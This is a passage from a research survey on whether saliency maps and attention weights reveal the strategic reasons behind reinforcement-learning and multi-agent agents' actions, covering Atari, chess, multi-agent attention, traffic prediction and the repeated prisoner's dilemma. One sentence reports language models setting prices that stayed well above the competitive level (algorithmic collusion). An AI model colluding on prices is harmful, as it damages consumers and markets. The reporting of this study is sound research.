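**The score in Amidar.** Amidar is a game like Pac-Man, in which the player has to cover a network of paths without meeting an enemy. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. One possible explanation is that the agent uses the score to keep track of where it is on a learned route. Atrey and colleagues changed only the displayed score in four ways:

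- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down.

The results for each change are averages over 50 runs of 1,000 steps. The agent earned less reward, often because it died early, and the size of the loss depended on the change. But the saliency of the score over time stayed close to the original. With object masking, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27. With blurring it was between −0.10 and −0.02, and with gradients it was never above 0.29.

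The map correctly marked the score as important, since tampering with the score harmed the agent. It could not show how the agent used the score or which change would do the most damage.

When Atrey and colleagues watched saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, enemies near the player seemed more salient, as one would expect if the agent had learned to avoid them. Over 1,000 frames, however, object saliency had no consistent relationship with distance. When they moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlations between object saliency and distance for the five enemies lay between −0.06 and 0.04. In maps made by blurring, nearer enemies were slightly more salient during ordinary play, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32, but moving the enemies had no consistent effect. The maps therefore don't support the inference that the agent learned to avoid nearby enemies, though it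 may still do so, because saliency doesn't have to increase with danger.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can suggest a hypothesis about an agent but can't confirm it. They recommend that researchers state what is salient, what the agent has supposedly learned and what behaviour should result, so that an experiment can prove the claim wrong. They tested one type of agent on two games, so their results don't show how often such claims are wrong, but the survey suggests that researchers rarely checked them.

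### Which pieces matter for one chess move

Saliency maps also often highlight things with no bearing on the chosen action, a problem that *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) addressed. In one chess position, the program Stockfish, playing White, moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. Removing White's queen makes every move worse, so earlier methods highlight it, although it plays no part in the trap. Removing a certain black pawn makes a different move better, so a method that measures any change in the policy highlights the pawn too.

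Their method, SARFA, removes one piece at a time and combines two measurements. The first, $\Delta p$, is the fall in the chosen move's probability when softmax converts the action values into probabilities. The second measures how little the other moves change relative to one another:

$$K=\frac{1}{1+D_{\mathrm{KL}}},\qquad S=\frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the probabilities of the other moves after and before the removal. A piece gets a high score $S$ only if both $\Delta p$ and $K$ are high. Suppose the chosen move has a value of 2 and two alternatives have values of 1 and 0.

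| Piece removed | New values of the three moves | Δp | K | SARFA score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queen | 1, 0, −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Knight that protects the bishop | 0, 1, 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Pawn | 2, 1, 3 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The queen's score is zero because it affects all the moves equally. The pawn's score is lower than the knight's but well above zero, so the correction for irrelevant pieces is only partial in this example.

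Puri and colleagues showed 15 chess puzzles to 40 fairly strong players. They compared SARFA with the policy and value differences of Greydanus and colleagues, and with the change in the chosen action's $Q$, a simpler score that Iyer and colleagues had introduced in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018).

| | No map | SARFA | Change in policy and value | Change in Q |
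| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puzzles solved | 56.67% | 72.41% | 40.84% | 24.60% |
| Average time (seconds) | 77.53 | 67.02 | 70.95 | 102.26 |

Players did worse with either of the older maps than with no map. Puri and colleagues write that the maps based on $Q$ were marginally better than no map, but their figures show the opposite. SARFA also did best at picking out the pieces that three experts had marked as important in 100 puzzles. Its AUC was 0.92, so an important piece outscored an unimportant one about 92% of the time.

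Both tests measure whether the maps help people find or justify a good move. A map can help someone find the winning move without being faithful to how Stockfish chose it. Agreement with the experts' markings likewise measures the maps' plausibility.

The maps also leave out most of the reason a chess player would give for a move. In one position, Stockfish sacrifices its queen, and SARFA highlights the queen, a rook and a bishop. The king has to take the queen, and the rook then gives checkmate because the bishop guards the escape square. Puri and colleagues supplied that sequence themselves. A map of the same three pieces would fit other plans, and researchers would have to look inside a chess program to find out whether it represents the later moves, as they have done with chess networks. SARFA also can't highlight an empty square, although an open line is often the reason a move works.

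*Advantage Actor-Critic with Reasoner* (2023) adds a second network, the Reasoner, to identify the purpose missing from saliency maps. The Reasoner predicts a label for the purpose of the agent's current action, such as "Breakout" or "Hovering", and a separate saliency map for each purpose shows which parts of the screen support that label. But the map explains the Reasoner's output, so it is informative about the agent only if the label is right.

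### What people learn about an agent

If one map is not enough, users can watch a strategy summary, which is a set of short clips from carefully selected situations. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) combined such summaries with saliency maps from layer-wise relevance propagation for agents that play Pac-Man. Participants saw either selected or random situations, with or without saliency maps, and analysed how different agents behaved. Careful selection of situations improved their analysis, but the results for the saliency maps were mixed.

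This suggests that people's understanding of a policy depends more on which moments they see than on which pixels are highlighted. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) kept the summaries but replaced the saliency maps, on the grounds that the maps had been lacking in this study. Summaries also have limits. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that in a changing environment, people may also need to understand how an agent adjusts its goals and plans.

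Reward decomposition splits an action's value by type of reward:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

For example, one part might be the points the agent expects for destroying enemies and another the penalty for harming friends. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, compared bar charts of these parts with saliency maps. They randomly assigned each session of participants to see the maps, the bars, both or neither. The 124 participants had never studied AI. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it chose which of four objects to attack, 14 times. Participants predicted each attack before seeing any explanation, and at the end they described how the agent made decisions.

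Participants who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Across all the groups, seeing the bars had a significant effect (p = 0.012), but the effect of the maps was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.086).

The two explanations seemed to help people notice different things. Only eight people noticed that the agent expected large penalties for harming friends even when it was attacking an enemy, and all eight had seen the bars. The agent had learned to expect these penalties while it was still exploring at random and sometimes hit its own side. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen the maps. About half of all participants saw maps, so this is only a weak sign that the maps helped.

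No group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions. On three decisions, the people with both explanations predicted worst and those with neither predicted best, apparently because some tried to take all the information into account. Iyer and colleagues found that object saliency maps and plain screenshots helped people equally to predict a Pac-Man agent's behaviour. Describing an agent well and predicting its next action are evidently different skills. Neither study gives much reason to think that saliency maps help with prediction.

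### Tracking saliency through training

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) use saliency maps in a way that answers some of Atrey and colleagues' criticism. They add up the saliency of all the pixels in each object, such as the ball or the bricks, and average the results over a fixed set of frames, which gives one profile per agent instead of one map per frame. They recompute the profile on the same frames throughout training, so any change in it must come from the network rather than from edges or bright colours in the picture.

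One study trained ten Breakout agents with each of four learning algorithms. By the end of training, the DQN and QR-DQN agents had about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for the A2C and PPO agents. QR-DQN reached about the same score as A2C and PPO, so skill alone doesn't explain the difference.

Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents failed almost completely, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of a similar number of pixels in the wall and the score display made no difference to any of them. The experiment confirmed a weakness that was visible in the profiles but not in the scores. This finding is about a policy rather than a single move, but it shows what the agents depend on, not what they are trying to do.

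Beylier and colleagues examined strategy more directly in a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward. The second ball still had some weight in the agents' profiles. When agents could reach only one of the two balls, they mostly went for the one with more saliency, but sometimes for the unrewarded one. Swapping the balls' colours didn't change this. The profiles showed that the second ball influenced the agents, but not why they sometimes chased it.

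They also trained simulated arms to press the correct one of four buttons. These agents relied more on the sensed position of the arm than on vision, perhaps because the buttons never moved. Agents trained with moving buttons had significantly more saliency on the buttons, which fits this explanation. But they performed far worse, averaging −4.5 compared with 76.4, so the two groups differed in more than what they relied on. A more direct test of the explanation would be to move the buttons for the agents trained with fixed ones.

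## Attention between agents in multi-agent learning

When several agents learn together, the best action for each depends on what the others do. Researchers often give such agents networks that attend over the other agents instead of over words or pixels, so a heatmap of the attention weights has one cell per agent. This heatmap seems closer to a strategic reason than a heatmap of a screen does, because it shows how much weight the network gives each of the other agents.

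### One vector per agent

Hoshen (2017), in *VAIN*, designed a network that predicts what the members of a group will do next. It turns each agent's features, such as its type and position, into a vector $e_j$ to pass on to the others and a vector $a_j$ that determines the weights:

$$w_{ij}=\frac{e^{-\lVert a_i-a_j\rVert^2}}{\sum_{m\neq i}e^{-\lVert a_i-a_m\rVert^2}},\qquad P_i=\sum_{j\neq i}w_{ij}\,e_j$$

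The network predicts agent $i$'s behaviour from $P_i$ and the agent's own features. If the squared distances from $a_i$ to three other agents are 0.5, 1 and 3, their weights are 0.59, 0.36 and 0.05. An agent gives no weight to itself, so the other agents' weights sum to 1 even when none of them matters.

Hoshen compared this network with one that treats all the other agents equally.

| | Equal treatment | Attention |
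| --- | --- | --- |
| Motion of 50 bouncing balls (error) | 0.510 | 0.135 |
| Positions of soccer players up to 4 seconds ahead (error in metres) | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Which chess piece moves next (accuracy) | 27.2% | 30.1% |

The maps for the balls made sense. In one picture, a ball on a collision course had a much higher weight than a closer ball that would miss. The weights in this task did not have to add up to 1. In soccer, the nearest players had the highest weights, the other field players had roughly equal ones, and the goalkeeper usually had none. Only the home team wore sensors, so opponents could not receive any weight.

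The chess attention maps were "not easily interpretable", although they tended to favour important and nearby pieces. Hoshen attributes the difficulty to interactions that involve many pieces at once. For example, a knight may be unable to move because a bishop attacks it and its own king stands behind it, and separate weights on the bishop and the king don't show that relation.

Attention reduced the prediction error in soccer by only about 1%, although the soccer attention map is easy to read. It helped more in chess, where the map is hard to read. A readable map therefore doesn't show that the attention weights matter much to the prediction.

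### Policies, critics and messages

The meaning of an attention weight on another agent depends on where the attention is in the system. When attention is part of the policy, as in Mott and colleagues' Atari agent, the weights affect the information the agent acts on.

Iqbal and Sha (2018), in *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put the attention in a critic instead. A critic is a second network that estimates how much reward an action will bring, and training uses its estimates to improve the policy. For agent $i$, with observation $o_i$ and action $a_i$, their critic computes

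$$Q_i=f_i\Big(g_i(o_i,a_i),\ \sum_{j\neq i}\alpha_{ij}v_j\Big)$$

where $f_i$ and $g_i$ are small networks, $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight on agent $j$, and $v_j$ summarises what agent $j$ sees and does. The policy receives only $o_i$, and after training the agents act without the critic.

One of Iqbal and Sha's tasks pairs four rovers at random with four towers. The rovers can't see their surroundings. Each tower can see its rover's position and destination, and can send it one of five signals. A rover's critic learned to put most of its attention weight on the tower paired with that rover. Iqbal and Sha describe this as the rover attending to the tower, but the rover's policy has no attention weights and receives only the signal. Putting weight on the tower is useful to the critic because the tower's observation contains the rover's position and destination, which largely determine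 the reward. An opponent's observation would be just as useful if it contained the same information.

They also trained a version with equal attention weights. It did badly on the rover task but was competitive at collecting treasure, and it scored −1.76 on a shared navigation task, compared with −1.74 for learned weights. As with Wiegreffe and Pinter's news classifiers, an attention map is a poor explanation of a model's behavior when the task doesn't need attention.

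*TarMAC* (Das, Gervet and colleagues, 2018) applied attention to messages between agents. Each agent broadcasts a message containing a signature and a content vector. The receiver computes a query and combines the messages as a transformer's attention head would, with the signatures as keys and the contents as values.

Every message reaches every one of these agents, and the sender influences the weight on its message only through its signature. A high weight reflects both sender and receiver. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), an overview of designs for multi-agent learning, describes this loosely when it says that the agents can select which others to communicate with. Because softmax never gives a weight of exactly 0, Das and colleagues warn that some of an agent's private information always leaks to its competitors.

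In one test, four agents searched a picture for different colours. Agent 4, which was looking for blue, began giving weight to agent 2's messages when agent 2 passed over blue, and later reached the blue shape. Das and colleagues think that each message's signature encoded the colour and its content encoded the location. The weights fit this account but can't confirm it, because they don't show what either vector contains. Attention raised the success rate to 85.8%, compared with 82.4% when messages were averaged equally. When all four agents were looking for red, the rate was 89.5% with both methods.

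Letting the agents exchange messages twice before they act raised success on a hard traffic task from 84.6% to 97.1%. But after the first round, a car's message may contain information from other cars. A second-round attention weight on that car may therefore reflect information from several cars, just as a weight on a word in a transformer's later layers may reflect information from several words.

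### A competitor or an obstacle

Motokawa and Sugawara (2023), in *Interpretability for Conditional Coordinated Behavior in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used attention inside the policy to explain how agents coordinate. Eight agents collect objects on a 25 × 25 grid. An agent gains 1 for each object of its assigned kind in its assigned regions and loses 1 for hitting a wall or another agent. Each agent sees the 7 × 7 cells around it, and the attention weights apply to parts of that view, so a weight "on another agent" is a weight on the part of the view where that agent stands.

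Agents of type B collect triangles in the top right and bottom left of the grid. Agents of type C collect triangles and stars, but only in the top half, so the two types compete only in the top right. The researchers showed a type B agent one near triangle and one far triangle. With no other agent in view, it went for the near one in both regions. They then placed a type C agent beside the near triangle. In the top right, the type B agent gave the type C agent an attention weight of 0.128 and went for the far triangle. In the bottom left, the weight was 0.106, and the type B agent still went for the near triangle.

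Motokawa and Sugawara conclude that the agent recognised competition in the top right and knew there was none in the bottom left. The agent's actions are fairly good evidence that it responds to a type C agent differently in the two regions, because its move changed in only one of them when a type C agent was added. The weights add little to this evidence, since they differ by 0.022 between the regions, while the weight on the far triangle differed by 0.108 when no type C agent was present.

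In a second experiment, the agent also received the positions of all objects on the grid. It saw two triangles at equal distances, in the region where the two types compete.

| Situation | Weight on right triangle | Weight on type C agent | Move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two triangles only | 0.130 | – | Left |
| Type C agent on the right | not given | 0.062 | Left |
| Seven more objects out of view on the right | 0.179 | – | Right |
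| Type C agent and the seven objects | 0.178 | 0.124 | Right |

Motokawa and Sugawara say the weight rose from 0.062 to 0.124 because the type C agent could be a competitor for the same objects. But it could already compete for the triangles before they added the seven objects. The type B agent also now moved towards the type C agent, which made a collision more likely, so the higher weight could mark an obstacle. The weight doubled even though the type C agent's presence didn't change the next move in either case.

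To separate the two explanations, the researchers could retrain the agents with type C assigned only to stars, which removes the competition but keeps the risk of collision. If the weight still doubled, competition would not be needed to explain the increase. They could also replace the type C agent with a wall, or block attention to that agent and see whether the type B agent takes a different route over the next few steps. Each test would need many positions and several training runs, whereas each published weight comes from a single situation. Motokawa and Sugawara acknowledge that they didn't evaluate the explanations quantitatively, which they say could be fatal in applications such as self-driving cars.

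### Whether a model uses other agents at all

Researchers who predict traffic and pedestrian movement have directly tested the influence of other agents. Their models predict where a target, such as a pedestrian or a car, will go, based on the recent paths of the target and its neighbours.

In *You Mostly Walk Alone*, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) use Shapley values to measure how much each neighbour improves a prediction. They remove a neighbour by cutting its connection to the target inside the network, and average the effect over different sets of remaining neighbours. Averaging matters if two pedestrians block the same path, because removing only one would change nothing. They then take the highest neighbour value in each scene and average these values over scenes. As a check, they add a random agent from another time or scene, which should score about zero.

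On standard datasets of pedestrians and traffic, the most helpful neighbour scored close to zero, about the same as a random agent. On basketball games, real players scored much higher than random ones. The prediction errors show the same pattern. (Their scales differ, so they are comparable only within a row.)

| Model and dataset | Error with neighbours | Error without neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- |
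| Trajectron++, pedestrians | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Trajectron++, driving | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| PECNet, university campus | 9.29 | 9.28 |
| Trajectron++, basketball | 4.86 | 6.62 |
| PECNet, basketball | 7.95 | 9.78 |

PECNet is the most relevant case because it uses attention to combine information about neighbours. On the campus data, one could map which neighbours had the highest weights, yet removing all the neighbours left the average error practically unchanged.

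A score near zero doesn't mean that people ignore each other, because the model may have failed to learn how they interact. A positive score doesn't prove influence either. If two pedestrians slow down for the same traffic light, one's motion can help predict the other's without affecting it. Makansi and colleagues accept a causal reading only if there is no such hidden common cause and no instantaneous influence.

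### Removing agents that should not matter

The average error can also stay nearly the same when the errors in individual scenes change a lot. If removing the neighbours raises the error by 0.15 metres in one scene and lowers it by 0.13 metres in another, the average error rises by only 0.01 metres, even though the error in each scene changes by 0.14 metres on average.

Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, measured how much the prediction error in each scene changed when they deleted all the irrelevant agents. Five people watched each recording from a self-driving car and marked every road user that affected how the car drove. An agent counted as relevant if even one person marked it, which left an average of 87% of agents as irrelevant. Across six versions of three prediction models, the typical change was 25–38% of the original error. For one model, the average error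 rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, but the error in each scene moved up or down by an average of 0.141 metres. The two architectures built mainly on attention were also affected.

The models distinguished relevant agents from irrelevant ones. Deleting the relevant agents changed the error by an average of 0.145 metres, compared with 0.051 for an equal number of irrelevant ones. But deletion improved the prediction about as often for both groups, in 43.0% of scenes for irrelevant agents and 42.7% for relevant ones.

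Some of the sensitivity may be reasonable. The labellers had instructions to ignore chains of influence, so in a queue of cars they marked only the one directly ahead, although the first car's braking can be informative. A scene with most of its agents missing is also unusual for a model. Roelofs and colleagues also suggest that the models may use other cars to work out where the road is. After some deletions, the predicted paths broke the rules of the road, even though the models received a map. If so, a parked car could get a high attention weight because its position helps the model locate the kerb.

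*Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso et al., 2026) supports the idea that effects cancel out. The researchers computed Shapley values for individual neighbours in newer models and found that a few neighbours improved the predictions, many more made them worse, and the two effects nearly cancelled. When they added neighbours to a scene from most to least helpful, the predictions first improved and then got worse. Which neighbours helped also varied between training runs of the same model, so a car's influence can depend on the random seed as well as on the traffic.

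*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes CaDeT, a method that treats features with high attention weights as causal and the rest as non-causal. CaDeT estimates the mean and variance of the non-causal features over a training batch, replaces those features with random samples from that distribution, and trains the model to keep its prediction stable. This can make the model depend less on those features, but it doesn't show that the features with high attention weights are the ones that influence drivers.

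### What a weight on another agent supports

A substantial weight on another agent is evidence that information from that agent could enter the calculation at that point, provided its value vector isn't close to zero, but not that the agent was a rival, a partner or a threat. The rover's critic would give a high weight to any agent whose observation revealed the destination, and a ball on a collision course gets a high weight even though it has no goal. To test whether a relationship matters to the policy, a researcher has to change the other agent's goal or abilities while keeping its position and movement the same, and make sure the first agent can detect the change.

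## Why a heatmap does not state a strategic reason

Zhu and colleagues claim that saliency maps may show which token changed an output but not why an agent chose its strategy. Their reasons are mostly practical. The input in a long interaction is a whole history of observations and messages, a user would have to make sense of dozens of attention heads, and the system may not reveal its attention weights. A better summary could solve some of these problems, so the claim would be stronger if it also held for a heatmap that was short, readable and perfectly faithful.

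Zhu and colleagues argue for the claim without testing it, and no published experiment seems to test it directly. A direct test would use agents that make the same moves for different, known reasons and check whether people could tell the agents apart by their heatmaps. The chess study by Puri and colleagues comes fairly close, but it measured whether a map helped players find the best move, not whether they could identify the program's reason for choosing it. Beylier and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning researchers usually make maps of one agent in a few situations and judge its strategy by eye, and Atrey and colleagues found that such judgements can fail once someone changes the game. Without a direct test, the claim rests on an argument, which a very simple game is enough to make.

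### A threat that never appears in the history

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives one player's payoffs.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, defecting earns a higher score whatever the other player does. If the game repeats, the other player can respond. A player using the Grim Trigger strategy cooperates until the opponent defects once, then defects forever.

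Suppose an agent plays against Grim Trigger, and each round counts $\delta$ times as much as the one before. The discount $\delta$ can also stand for the chance that there will be another round. Cooperating forever and defecting forever are then worth

$$V_C=\frac{3}{1-\delta},\qquad V_D=5+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

With $\delta=0.9$, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14. With $\delta=0.3$, defection wins by about 5.4 to 4.3. The two are equal at $\delta=0.5$.

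At 0.9, the agent has a good strategic reason to cooperate, because the opponent would punish a defection. But after ten rounds of mutual cooperation, the history that the agent reads contains only "cooperate". The punishment has not happened, so no token records it, and a heatmap of the history cannot highlight it.

In game theory, a strategy gives an action for every history that could occur. A game of ten rounds has 349,525 histories after which a player might have to move, and one play reaches only ten of them, so it shows only a small part of a player's strategy. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) faced the same difficulty in studying language models that set prices for competing sellers. The models kept prices well above the competitive level, but the price data showed only what the sellers did, not what they would have done if one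 of them had cut its price.

### What a heatmap can show about the strategy

A researcher can avoid part of this problem by editing the history. Suppose both players have cooperated for five rounds. The researcher changes one past move to "defect" and checks whether the agent now defects in round 6. The table shows the results for four well-known strategies. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its own last move if that move earned 3 or 5 and otherwise switches.

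| | Opponent's move in round 2 | Opponent's move in round 5 | Agent's own move in round 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperate | No | No | No |
| Tit-for-tat | No | Yes | No |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | No | Yes | Yes |
| Grim Trigger | Yes | Yes | No |

All four strategies produce the same history against a cooperative opponent, so we can't distinguish them by their moves, but we can with this heatmap. This depends on replacing "cooperate" with "defect". Deleting the word, or taking a gradient at the original history, wouldn't necessarily show how the agent responds to a defection.

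An edited history can also be one that the agent would never produce. Changing the opponent's move in round 2 to defection leaves a history in which Grim Trigger cooperates in rounds 3 to 5, which it would never do after a defection. A language model might treat this as evidence that it is playing a forgiving strategy. Changing one move at a time can also miss that the agent's choice depends on the opponent's moves. If the opponent defected in rounds 2 and 4 of the original history, Grim Trigger still defects when either move is changed to cooperation, so both moves score 0, as they would for an agent that always defects.

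### Two agents with the same strategy and different reasons

Even if we know that an agent plays Grim Trigger, we still don't know why. One agent might predict that its opponent would never forgive a defection, compare a payoff of 30 for cooperating with 14 for defecting, and cooperate. If the opponent defected, this agent would expect more defections and defect too. Another might have learned to imitate Grim Trigger players from records of their play, without predicting anything about its opponent.

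Let $A(x)$ and $B(x)$ be the two agents' probabilities of cooperating after a history $x$. If $A(x)=B(x)$ for every $x$, then for any edited history $x'$

$$A(x)-A(x')=B(x)-B(x')$$

Every erasure test therefore gives the two agents the same scores. So do LIME and SHAP, which also use only inputs and outputs. Gradients and integrated gradients will match too if the agents produce the same outputs for all embeddings, including those that lie between real words. Any method that satisfies implementation invariance, the axiom from Sundararajan and colleagues, cannot distinguish these two reasons.

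Attention weights and layer-wise relevance propagation use the network's internal calculations, so their maps could differ between the two agents. But the maps of two imitators trained from different random seeds could also differ. A difference is informative only if the researcher knows what the internal states represent.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the model's internal steps. "It cooperates until the first defection" is behaviourally faithful to both agents, while "It compares the value of cooperating with the value of defecting" is explanatorily faithful only to the first agent.

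The two agents behave the same way only while $\delta$ stays the same. If both learn that $\delta$ has fallen to 0.3, the first will start to defect and the second may not. An imitator that had memorised more cases could match the first agent here too, so behaviour never rules out imitation. Imitation becomes a less likely explanation as an agent responds correctly to more changes that it is unlikely to have seen in training.

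### Opponents that cannot respond

An attribution method changes one agent's input and measures that agent's output without letting the other agents respond, so it is poorly suited to identifying a reason that concerns their response. For example, suppose cooperating is worth 30 to an agent, and defecting forever is worth only 14 when the opponent can respond. If an analyst assumes instead that the opponent will keep cooperating, defecting forever appears to be worth $5/(1-0.9)=50$, and the agent's cooperation looks like a mistake.

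Causal games combine game theory with causal models. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* distinguishes changes an experimenter makes to such a game before the agents choose their policies from changes made afterwards. *Discovering Agents* (2022) explains that agents know about the earlier changes and can adapt to them, but can't adapt to the later ones even if their policies no longer make sense. A saliency calculation counts as a later change, because it leaves every policy as it was.

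Suppose round 10 will be the last. If only our agent knows this and the opponent still plays Grim Trigger, our agent does best by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth. If both players know and can choose new policies, each expects the other to defect in round 10. Defecting in round 9 then can't make round 10 worse for either player, and the same argument applies to every earlier round, so in theory they defect from the start. A heatmap computed with the old policies can't show this change. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the theory to changes that some agents know about and others don't. A researcher needs this extension to describe both versions of the experiment.

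### Agents that are nearly certain

Saturation also affects the gradients of a confident agent. If the agent chooses between two actions and $z$ is the difference between their logits, the probability $p$ of cooperating has the slope

$$\frac{dp}{dz}=p(1-p)$$

The slope is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 but only 0.0099 when $p$ is 0.99. Suppose a tit-for-tat agent cooperates with probability 0.99, and a defection by the opponent would lower this to 0.01. The logit difference would fall by about 9.2. Multiplying this by the slope gives a drop in probability of only 0.09, but the actual drop would be 0.98. The agent depends completely on the opponent's last move, yet its gradient scores could be almost as small as those of an agent that ignores the history.

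This problem is easier to fix than the others. The researcher can explain the logit difference instead of the probability, or replace the opponent's move and run the agent again.

### Prompts that contain the payoffs

A language-model agent's input usually contains more than a list of moves. The prompt may include the payoffs, the chance of another round and messages from the opponent, such as "If you defect once, I will defect for the rest of the game". The threat is then part of the input, so a heatmap can highlight it. This is the best objection to the argument so far, and it is partly right.

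If an agent calculates $V_C-V_D$ from the four payoffs with $\delta=0.9$, gradient times input scores the payoff of 3 at +30, the 5 at −5, the 1 at −9 and the 0 at 0. These scores add up to 16, which is $V_C-V_D$ (30 − 14). A heatmap with this pattern would be decent evidence that the agent weighs future rounds, although a language model reads payoffs as tokens, so its scores wouldn't be this exact.

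But an agent that expects tit-for-tat instead of Grim Trigger would produce the same four scores if it compared the same two plans, because defecting forever against tit-for-tat also earns 5 once and 1 in every later round. The heatmap therefore doesn't show whether the agent expects its opponent to forgive. A high score on a payoff or a threat shows that the output depends on it, but not which comparison the agent used it in.

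The same ambiguity arises with an opponent's past moves. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments between language models and hand-written strategies, using the payoffs above, and asked the models to explain each move. In one match, Google's Gemini defected in round 4 and wrote that its opponent had defected twice, cooperated once and seemed likely to defect again. The opponent was playing generous tit-for-tat, which cooperates first, defects only in reply to a defection, and forgives one defection in ten. Gemini must therefore have defected in rounds 1 and 2, and the opponent's two defections were retaliation.

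This match had a 25% chance of ending after each round. Against this opponent, cooperating from round 4 on would have been worth 9.3, compared with 5.6 for defecting, if Gemini had also defected in round 3, and 12 compared with 9.2 if it hadn't. Even an accurate heatmap that highlighted the opponent's two defections would not show whether Gemini took them as retaliation or as a sign of a hostile opponent, and the right response depends on which they were.

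### Payoffs that a model hardly uses

An agent may also have the payoffs in its prompt but choose mainly for another reason. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026), four open language models played 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves, with the same payoffs as above. The table shows how often the first player cooperated when it had to answer without reasoning first.

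| | Game named | Neutral description | Neutral description, actions called Circle and Square |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 2% | 51% | 72% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 100% | 52% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 100% | 100% | 36% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 47% |

The three larger models cooperated for 50 rounds, but renaming the actions cut their cooperation by about half or more, even though it didn't affect the punishment. The words "Cooperate" and "Defect" therefore account for much of the behaviour, which an observer could have attributed to fear of punishment. A faithful heatmap might have given a useful hint by highlighting these words. But an agent that cared only about the payoffs would also have to read the action names to answer, so its heatmap might highlight them too.

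The finding doesn't carry over to models that reason first. When Llama 3 70B wrote out its reasoning before each move, it defected almost every time.

The experiment also includes the closest thing to a direct test of whether attention explains strategic choice. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos switched off the five heads in Llama 3 8B that attend most to the opponent's past moves, both individually and together. Switching off any one head changed the probability of cooperating by at most 0.072, and switching off all five changed it by 0.041. For comparison, switching off all 32 heads in one layer changed it by 0.220. Attention to the opponent's moves was therefore a poor indicator of what determined the choice.

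The comparison sets five heads against 32, so the total effects can be misleading. The effect per head is about the same in both groups (0.008 and 0.007), so the selected heads may have been ordinary ones. The model has 1,024 heads, and Lekeas and Stamatopoulos limit their conclusion to the five they tested.

### Tests that could reveal a reason

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition of intention that suggests what to test. An agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if some other action would be just as good, provided the other action were also guaranteed to cause that outcome. In the paper's example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them.

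To test whether an agent cooperates in order to keep its opponent cooperating, we can guarantee the opponent's cooperation and see whether the agent defects. Several other changes to the game have a similar effect, and some should make no difference. The table assumes an original discount factor of 0.9 and a Grim Trigger opponent that has cooperated so far.

| Change to the game | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
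| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30 | 14 |
| The agent alone learns that this is the last round | 3 | 5 |
| The opponent can no longer see the agent's moves | 30 | 50 |
| The chance of another round falls to 30% | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| All payoffs are ten times larger | 300 | 140 |
| The actions have neutral names | 30 | 14 |

An agent that cooperates only to avoid punishment should defect after the first three changes and keep cooperating after the last two. If the agent understood the changes, this pattern would be much better evidence of a strategic reason than any heatmap of the original game.

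Researchers have used several of these changes. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) describes a module that multiplies all the payoffs by the same number. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the actions Blue and Yellow, and compares games against one opponent with games in which the opponent changes between rounds. If the opponent changes and the next one doesn't know the history, a defection can't lead to punishment. However, the prompt also gives the model the role of a human with a limited ability to compute optimal strategies, which may affect its choices.

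The evidence on whether models respond to the chance of another round is mixed. Payne and Alloui-Cros report that their models played differently when matches were likely to end sooner and often mentioned this in their explanations. *CoopEval* (2026) found that cooperation in repeated games was insensitive to $\delta$, as did an earlier study of the prisoner's dilemma. The size of the change matters, because a small one may not change which move is better. The main tournaments of Payne and Alloui-Cros used a 10% or 25% chance of ending after each round, and cooperating against Grim Trigger earns more than defecting in both cases (30 against 14, and 12 against 8). Defecting earns more only in their extra tournament with a 75% chance (5.3 against 4). They also ran each tournament once, with a mix of players that changed from phase to phase, so a difference between tournaments may not come from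 the models' view of the future.

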